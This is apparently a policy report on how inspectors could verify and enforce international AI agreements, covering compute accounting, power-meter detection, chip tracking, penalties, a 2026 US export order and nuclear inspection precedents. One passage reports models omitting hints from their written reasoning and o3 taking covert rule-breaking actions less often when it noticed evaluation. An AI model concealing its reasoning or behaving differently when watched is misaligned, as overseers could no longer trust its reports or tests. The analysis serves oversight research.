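With four false alarms for every true finding, an inspectorate cannot accuse a developer on the basis of an alarm alone. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking the developer for an explanation, then increasing the sampling around the suspicious work. The IAEA does something similar when its figures don't add up, and may ask a plant to take a new inventory of its nuclear material. The equivalent at an AI company would be to review every job the same team ran that month. This should settle most false alarms without a formal dispute, but it takes time.

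### Finding a breach in time

A finding is only useful for prevention if it comes early enough. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, define an early warning as one that comes before a country has gained a meaningful advantage from its violation. More generally, inspection can prevent harm only if

**time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide < time from breach to harm**

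The IAEA's goals for detecting diverted nuclear material roughly reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts. The agency aims to detect diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

Post-training can be much faster. The MIRI draft treaty bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP. A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed could do that much computation in about three days. In the invented case above, inspectors would have only a 54 per cent chance of picking a forbidden job in that time. Suppose they are lucky and find one on the first day, but need two days to confirm it, and a regulator takes three more to decide. The order would then arrive three days after the developer had finished the model.

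Inspectors can check faster if they have more staff. According to Baker and colleagues, making checks several times faster usually raises their cost by about the same factor. The invented case fits this, since reviewing 800 jobs a day instead of 100 gives the same 92 per cent chance in one day instead of ten. But more reviewers do not make a regulator decide faster, so beyond a certain point it is better to shorten the later steps. The emergency stop in the model clause does this by letting an inspector halt the work before confirming her suspicion. However, with four false alarms for every true finding, she could not use it on every flagged job.

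How fast inspectors need to be depends on the rule. A main training run lasts months, so weekly checks might be enough to enforce a limit on its size. A rule on isolating test environments needs an automatic alarm, because an escaped agent can do damage within hours. A finished model falls somewhere in between, because an order can still stop a company from using it but may do little good if someone has already copied the parameters elsewhere.

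### Why a job can be hard to judge

The 1 per cent false-alarm rate depends on reviewers usually being able to tell a forbidden job from a permitted one, and under some proposed rules they could not. In April 2025 OpenAI published PaperBench, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers. A developer can use it to check whether a model is becoming dangerously good at AI research, but can also use similar tasks to train a model to do such research better. Both uses would appear in the job log as a model attempting to reproduce papers and a program scoring its attempts.

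Safety research often makes models more useful too. Researchers worked on training models with human feedback partly to make them follow people's wishes, and this technique became a foundation of commercial chatbots. If a treaty banned "capabilities research", inspectors would have to judge the purpose of each experiment, and they would be wrong much more often. If they wrongly flagged 10 per cent of innocent jobs, false alarms in the hypothetical case would outnumber true findings forty to one.

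Rules should therefore describe things that inspectors can observe. For example, an inspector can check whether the scores from a dangerous-capability test are used to adjust the model's parameters, how much compute a job used, and whether it had access to the internet. However, a developer can follow such rules and still do what legislators feared. Baker and colleagues accept this limitation and treat choosing good technical rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

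AI agents also make inspection harder, because they now write much of the code and many of the records that inspectors would read. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2025 that more than 30 per cent of the company's new code included AI suggestions that people had accepted, and agents have become much more capable since. When an agent has written an experiment and its documentation, the engineer in charge may not be able to explain the details in an interview.

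An agent's own account of its work may also be misleading. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave models questions with hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its written reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time. An inspector should therefore check an agent's notes against records the agent could not write or change, such as those from a network device. If she uses AI to read so much text, she can wipe its memory after the inspection to protect the company's secrets, as Baker and colleagues note. But someone would have to check samples of the AI's work, because AI agents made errors in the investigation at OpenAI.

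Testing the model directly does not avoid these problems, because the model may recognise the test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules had cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in their tests. However, the trained model also remarked more often that it was being evaluated, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use. Inspectors can make tests more realistic, but a completely realistic test may need real access to other systems, which is how the July accidents began.

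### Whether the declarations are complete

Inspectors can check for undeclared jobs by comparing the computation a developer's chips could have done with the computation its declared jobs needed. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. The main difficulty is that a busy chip may do anywhere from under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of the useful work it is rated for, depending on the task and the engineers' skill.

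Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s and declares a 30-day training run of about 10^25 operations. At 40 per cent of the chips' rated speed, the run would occupy all of them for the whole month, so the declaration seems to account for all their use. But if the engineers have secretly reached 50 per cent, the run takes only 24 days. The developer could use the other six for an undeclared job of about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, more than twice the limit in the MIRI draft.

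Inspectors could guard against this by assuming that every developer reaches 50 per cent. An honest company that manages only 40 could not then account for a fifth of its chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such companies to become more efficient, with compensation if necessary, but a company that has just failed an inspection may suspect that the offer is an attempt to learn how it works.

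Power meters can help inspectors tell whether chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. In most large training runs, thousands of chips compute together, then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Answering questions produces no such rhythm because requests arrive at random. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a determined government could probably defeat attempts to classify work from power use, but newer results are more encouraging.

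*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method from sonar that can follow a rhythm as it drifts. The tests used simulated data centres whose operators claimed to be serving customers. When the operator did nothing to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of power readings, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, which an inspectorate could fit to an existing building.

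A 1 per cent false-alarm rate would be too high for continuous use. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so each site would produce about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the readings over a whole day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. The method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs that used the most effective disguise they tried. In small experiments, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93 to 267 per cent more compute.

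These results come from a computer model, and nobody has yet repeated them in a real data centre. Other work with a regular rhythm can also cause false alarms. A more basic limitation is that the method can detect training but can't identify which model is being trained. It would be useful at a site that claims only to serve customers, but at a developer's main data centre, where everyone knows that training is going on, inspectors would still need the job logs.

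### Finding undeclared sites

Inspectors have no logs from a site they do not know about. The best way to start looking for such sites is to track the chips, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. It is harder to find chips that companies bought before tracking began.

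Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. When it searched public sources for large data centres, it found the sites of only 15 per cent of the chips. An inspectorate with legal powers would do much better, but even if it located 99 per cent of the chips, it would miss about 200,000, enough for several very large clusters.

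Satellites can help inspectors find data centres. Analysts look for cooling equipment, and infrared images can reveal waste heat. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. Below that size, a data centre begins to look like an ordinary building. Yet 10,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in about three days.

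Electricity and customs records can help inspectors find smaller sites, such as a warehouse that uses far more power than its business explains. But these records would also produce false alarms. If a country had 10,000 buildings that could hold a small cluster, and five actually did, a screening method that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would produce about 100 false leads. The MIRI draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year, so inspectors would need other evidence to choose between the leads.

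That evidence may come from people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 300 people knew about a secret project and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 95 per cent. With 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. A government could reduce the chance further by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely. AI agents may also let a project manage with fewer people.

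Baker and colleagues suggest protecting potential informants by having companies send relevant employees on regular visits to an office run by the inspectors. If every visit lasts the same time, nobody outside can tell who has reported something. This would work for a declared company and its suppliers, but a state hiding an entire laboratory would not send its staff. Some of those staff may have worked for declared companies, though, and their former colleagues may notice that several specialists in the same field have disappeared.

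The largest AI projects would be hard to hide because they need so many chips, so much power and so many staff. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would use about ten times as much power as the smallest cluster that satellites can find. But if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 10,000 in just over two years, which would put it near the limit of what satellites can find.

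Smugglers have already moved large numbers of AI chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024. In December 2025, American prosecutors said that a single network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At about $31,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,000 H100s, which could perform 10^24 operations in about six days.

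A developer may not need to move any chips. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from a Chinese company had taken training data to Malaysia and rented servers with Nvidia chips there. In a case like this, inspectors may know where every chip is but not who is using it. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report large rentals to the inspectorate, which could add up what one customer rents from several suppliers.

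Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. In May 2025 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters that it had post-trained on computers around the world. The model was much smaller than the leading ones, so it does not prove that the most capable models can be trained this way. But reinforcement learning suits this arrangement, because separate computers can attempt tasks and send back only the results. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres, perhaps with 5,000 chips or fewer.

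Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous work comes to need less compute, the search for hidden chips will fail before the other checks do. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, because whistleblowers and chip records can still expose a project that satellites would miss. Both would work better if governments started registering chips now, because inspectors will later have to find every chip sold without a record before a treaty takes effect.

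## What happens when access is refused or a rule is broken

A company that refuses to admit inspectors breaks the law of the country it works in, and that country can send police, fine the company or cut off its supply of chips. When a state refuses, it breaks a promise to other states, but they have no police force to make it comply.

### A company blocks an inspector

Suppose a developer is training a model on 100,000 rented chips, and a manager refuses an inspector's request for the network logs of a test environment. The law has to distinguish a refusal like this from an objection. Under the revised inspection clause, a company can take an objection to a judge, who must rule within 72 hours. The company pays no penalty if it objects in good faith and preserves the records. A company that locks inspectors out, disconnects a log feed or deletes files has refused.

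| Day | What the authorities do | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The inspector records the refusal, orders the company to preserve all records and has the training run suspended for up to 72 hours | The chips stand idle at $4.8 million a day in rent |
| Thursday | A judge orders the company to admit her | Police may go with her, and anyone who disobeys is in contempt of court |
| Friday | The regulator imposes a daily fine, counted from Monday | About $6.4 million a day for a company with a turnover of $47 billion |
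| Next Monday | The regulator suspends the developer's licence and tells the cloud company to disconnect the chips | No covered training anywhere |
| Later | Prosecutors charge the people who gave the orders | Fines or prison for individuals |

The daily fine in the table follows EU competition law, which lets the Commission fine a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day until it submits to an inspection. Even that fine would be only slightly more than the developer already pays for the chips, so a company in a close race might pay it and carry on.

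Disconnecting the chips is more effective because it stops the work the company is trying to protect. The cloud company will probably obey an order to disconnect them, since it has other customers and its own licence to lose. If the developer owns the data centre, officials would have to seal the equipment themselves. In either case, officials should copy the logs first, because cutting the power can destroy evidence. They should also leave the chips that serve customers running, since some of those customers may be hospitals.

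Executives need to face personal penalties, because a company can treat a fine as a cost of business. American law already provides up to 20 years in prison for anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation. An AI statute could also require each developer to name a senior manager responsible for access, so that nobody can claim someone else decided to refuse it. The commentary on the draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It suggests a much harsher model for people who pursue banned research. It cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which allowed the death penalty for sharing nuclear secrets with treasonous intent. Penalties that severe would probably frighten engineers out of talking to inspectors.

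The penalty for refusing an inspection should be at least as heavy as the penalty for the worst thing an inspector might find. Otherwise a company with something serious to hide will be better off refusing. The regulator could also presume the worst about whatever the company withheld, as American rules require when a power station's chimney monitor fails for long periods.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

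In June 2026 the US government forced two AI models off the market in one evening, without any inspection law. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company received a letter about its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The letter, from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could have access to them, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no basis for the restrictions. Anthropic could not easily tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

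Restoring access to the models took longer than cutting it off. Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 on 26 June, in a letter that did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

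The government used export control law. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, it relied mainly on a power in a 2018 act to set interim controls on emerging technologies. The Commerce Department delivered the order as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The department often sends such letters to firms that sell chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

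These letters are fast because they skip most of the usual checks. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). With a few exceptions, the U.S. Code also exempts export controls from the general law on administrative procedure, including its rules on public comment and court review. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, but courts seldom rule on such a challenge within days.

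Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose, complained about both the evidence and the procedure. It believed that the order rested on a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards that had exposed a few minor software flaws, all of them already known and ones that other companies' models could also find. Kessler said that the government had made its own assessment of the risks, but the letter did not include it, so outsiders could not compare it with Anthropic's. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected that the government had published no criteria and had applied the controls to a firm it was already fighting in court over a Pentagon blacklisting. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statute to set out the process.

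It was also unclear whether the law applied, because the models stayed on servers while customers sent them questions. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that it is unsettled whether this kind of access counts as an export. Anthropic still obeyed the order within hours. The order seems to have made an impression on other companies too, since Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not share their models voluntarily.

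The episode shows that a government can stop the use of a model much faster than it can find out what a company has done. The letter gave officials no right to enter a building or read a log. It could still have slowed development, because foreign engineers could not work with the models without a licence. An inspection statute could allow equally fast action and address most of the complaints if it required written reasons, a hearing within days and an expiry date. Lutnick imposed this order "until further notice". If emergency orders lapsed after 14 days unless a judge confirmed them, it would have ended on 26 June without that confirmation.

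### When a fine deters

A company that compares costs and benefits will obey a rule only if

**chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule**

The EU's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of turnover. For Anthropic, which reported a revenue run rate of $47 billion in May 2026, the maximum would be about $1.4 billion. If a violation had a 50 per cent chance of being detected, the expected fine would be at most about $0.7 billion.

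Even this figure is probably too high. A run rate projects a full year's revenue from a recent short period, such as a month. The EU bases its fines on turnover in the previous financial year, which can be far lower for a fast-growing company. If that turnover were $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million and the expected cost $150 million.

The gain from a violation could be much larger than the expected fine. The Straits Times put Anthropic's valuation at over $900 billion in June. If breaking a rule gave a company of that size a lead that raised its value by 1 per cent, its owners would gain $9 billion, almost 13 times the fine they could expect. The table shows what would deter them. The last column assumes that a company also loses the whole gain if it is caught, for example because a regulator makes it delete the model. The Federal Trade Commission has already made companies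 delete algorithms they had built with improperly obtained data.

| Chance of detection | Expected cost of a $1.4 billion fine | Fine needed if the company keeps the $9 billion | Fine needed if it loses the $9 billion when caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.1 billion | $90 billion | $81 billion |
| 50% | $0.7 billion | $18 billion | $9 billion |
| 90% | $1.3 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |

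A $1.4 billion fine deters violations in only one case, where inspectors catch nine violations in ten and the company has to give up what it gained. When detection is unlikely, the fine would have to exceed the company's annual revenue, and no court is likely to impose that. Improving detection and taking away the gain are therefore more useful than raising the fine further. The gain is hard to take away if the company has already used the model to design its successor, because deleting the original doesn't remove the successor's abilities.

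The calculation is simpler for an open refusal. Shutting out an inspector is obvious, so the chance of detection is close to 100 per cent, and the penalty only has to exceed what the company gains by hiding its records. Taking its products off the market could quickly impose a penalty that large. For a company with annualised revenue of $47 billion, 11 days without sales would cost about as much as the $1.4 billion fine.

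People don't always calculate this way. A manager willing to risk $1.4 billion of shareholders' money may not be willing to risk a year in prison, which is another reason to make executives liable.

### A state blocks the inspectorate

The draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It sets out a procedure for when a government won't let inspectors into one of its data centres. A state with a concern notifies the suspected state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days for that explanation. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the draft treaty's executive council may spend a day seeking consensus before it votes on a challenge inspection. The host then has 24 hours to open the site.

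That comes to about a week, in which 10,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their rated speed could perform 2.4 × 10^24 operations, more than twice the draft's limit for a training run. The council can avoid most of this delay by acting on intelligence from its own analysts without waiting for the exchange of letters. But the draft also requires the inspected state to approve the officials on the team, so a government could cause further delay by objecting to them. Agreeing on a list of inspectors in advance, as the draft intends, would prevent this.

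If the state still refuses, the council can find that it has violated the treaty. The council can then demand more monitoring, tell the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls protective actions. A government that has refused inspectors access is unlikely to hand over its chips at the council's request, so in practice other governments would have to pressure it to comply.

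International law lets the other countries take countermeasures, which are suspensions of some of their own obligations to the offender. They must first demand compliance, and their response must be proportionate and not involve force. They could, for example, stop admitting the offender's inspectors or withhold chips they had promised it. Only the UN Security Council can make sanctions binding on every country, and any one of the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can veto them. The three best-known nuclear refusals show how countries have used these powers in practice.

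### Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its weapons programmes under inspection. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with uranium enrichment equipment. In July the IAEA's Board found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement. In September inspectors found papers about a nuclear weapons programme, and Iraq held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they refused to return the papers. Iraq gave way each time, but it had just lost a war, it was under a near-total trade embargo, and the permanent members of the Council were united.

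In 1998 Iraq ended its cooperation and the inspectors left, and nobody searched for hidden weapons for almost four years. The inspectors lost what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record from cameras, seals and visits that saves them from starting again each time. After they returned, the IAEA told the Security Council in March 2003 that they had found no sign that the nuclear programme had resumed. The United States and its allies invaded that month without a new resolution, which France had said it would veto, and found no active nuclear weapons programme. Iraq could have rebuilt its programme during the gap without anyone knowing, and the gap also left it unable to prove that it hadn't.

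### North Korea

North Korea accepted safeguards in 1992 and told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The IAEA's samples did not match that account. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two sites that might hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. The agency's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which in May called on the country to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal with one day of the notice period left.

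In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor before inspectors could select and mark the rods that might have revealed how much plutonium it had made earlier. Inspectors could not recover that information later. A deal with the United States then froze the reactor under IAEA monitoring until December 2002, when North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty immediately, arguing that its earlier notice of withdrawal had only one day left to run. The IAEA Board again referred the case to the Security Council, which imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

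### Iran

By 2022 Iran had removed many of the IAEA's cameras. On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. Israel attacked the next day, and at the end of the month the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, describes what followed. In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, though the agency's director-general insisted that the safeguards agreement did not allow this. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement ten weeks later, on the day the Board passed another resolution against Iran.

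The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, 15 months after its finding. By November inspectors had visited only the power station at Bushehr, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The agency could not say what had become of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. It had also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the war. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors were due to visit the plant the morning the bombing began, and that its exact location remains unconfirmed. The agency says it can no longer rule out that Iran has diverted the uranium, though it does not claim that this has happened.

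The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a good way around the veto in the UN Security Council. The old UN sanctions would return 30 days after a party complained of a serious breach unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned that September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which weakened them considerably. An AI treaty could still copy the idea by making its penalties automatic unless a large majority votes to stop them.

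A gap in monitoring would do more damage with AI than it has with uranium. If Iran lets inspectors back in, they can weigh the remaining uranium, but nobody can measure afterwards what a chip computed. If a government cut off the monitoring of 10,000 H100s for 30 days, the chips could perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in the MIRI draft, and staff could copy the resulting model to a drive and wipe the machines. Bombing the data centre would not destroy the copy. The inspectorate would have to assume that the state had the most capable model those chips could have produced.

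### Chips and markets

Outside the UN, the most obvious way to put pressure on a country is to withhold advanced chips. The If Anyone Builds It draft makes this a standing rule by allowing only members to own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence. Members must also help, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop such development elsewhere. Scher and colleagues would add sanctions and visa bans, and would offer access to AI infrastructure as a reward for joining. Their proposal depends on nearly every country taking part, because they estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint American and Chinese pause perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

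An embargo works slowly because it doesn't affect the chips a country already has. With 100,000 H100s, a state could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about seven hours. An embargo would matter more over several years, as chips fail and rivals buy better ones, though smuggling and domestic production would weaken it. It is therefore more useful for persuading countries to join than for stopping a violation. If suppliers delivered chips in quarterly batches, and only to countries with a clean inspection record, a government that refused inspection would stop receiving new chips within months.

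Countries without a chip industry could instead ban a developer's products until its home government admits inspectors. The EU market is large enough for such a ban to hurt the developer. This would put pressure on a company that sells to the public, but hardly any on a military laboratory or a developer that keeps its best model for itself.

The last measure Scher and colleagues propose is to disrupt dangerous development "if needed". That might be feasible against a small country without allies, but a government that sabotaged or bombed a data centre in the United States, China or Russia would risk a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues accept such dangers because they believe superintelligence could kill everyone. Someone who thinks that risk is much lower will not find those dangers worth accepting.

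### Who enforces the rules against the enforcers

All of these measures are weakest against the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies and a veto in the Security Council. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, they would also be the first members of the council that judges violations. American companies design most advanced chips, so an embargo on the United States would have to come from Taiwan, the Netherlands or South Korea, which supply essential parts of the chip supply chain but depend on Washington for their security. The Fable 5 order gave other countries some idea of this dependence. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies, who had broken no rule, were frustrated at relying on decisions made in Washington.

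Supporters of mutual inspection reply that the two powers don't need a higher authority if each can punish the other. If one stopped admitting inspectors, the other would do the same, and each government, no longer able to see its rival's work, would have to assume that the race had resumed. The deterrence condition still applies, but the penalty is now the loss of the agreement. A government will keep admitting inspectors as long as it values being able to see its rival's work, and its rival's restraint, more than what it could gain in secret.

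This is a reasonable account of why arms control between Washington and Moscow lasted as long as it did, but it depends on a rough balance. A country that believed it was a few months from a decisive lead would have little to fear from the end of the agreement, and a country far behind would also lose little by ending it. Mutual inspection also gives nothing to third countries, which could not punish the two powers if both ignored the rules. Those countries would have more influence if they held seats on the council. In the *If Anyone Builds It* version, elected members hold ten of the 15 seats, so they could outvote the great powers but could not force them to comply.

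### Leaving the treaty

A state can also escape inspection lawfully by withdrawing from the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members leave on three months' notice if they explain which "extraordinary events" have endangered their supreme interests. That notice period would be far too short for an AI treaty, because in 90 days 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, 300 times the limit in the MIRI draft. A government could give notice on the day it started a forbidden run and no longer be bound by the treaty when the run finished.

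A longer notice period would help only if inspections continued throughout and the period stopped running whenever the state obstructed them. If a state suspends its withdrawal and later resumes it, the treaty should also require a new full notice period, which would have prevented North Korea from leaving on one day's notice. The Security Council affirmed in 2009 that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before it left. It also encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand it back if the buyer withdraws.

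Chip exporters could write the same condition into their contracts, but collecting 100,000 chips from an unwilling government is not realistic. It might work better to sell chips that need a new digital key every few months and stop working without one. A state that left the treaty would then be unable to use its newest chips after the next renewal date, and nobody would have to enter its territory. The chips sold so far don't need such keys, so a government that planned to leave could still train AI on its old ones.
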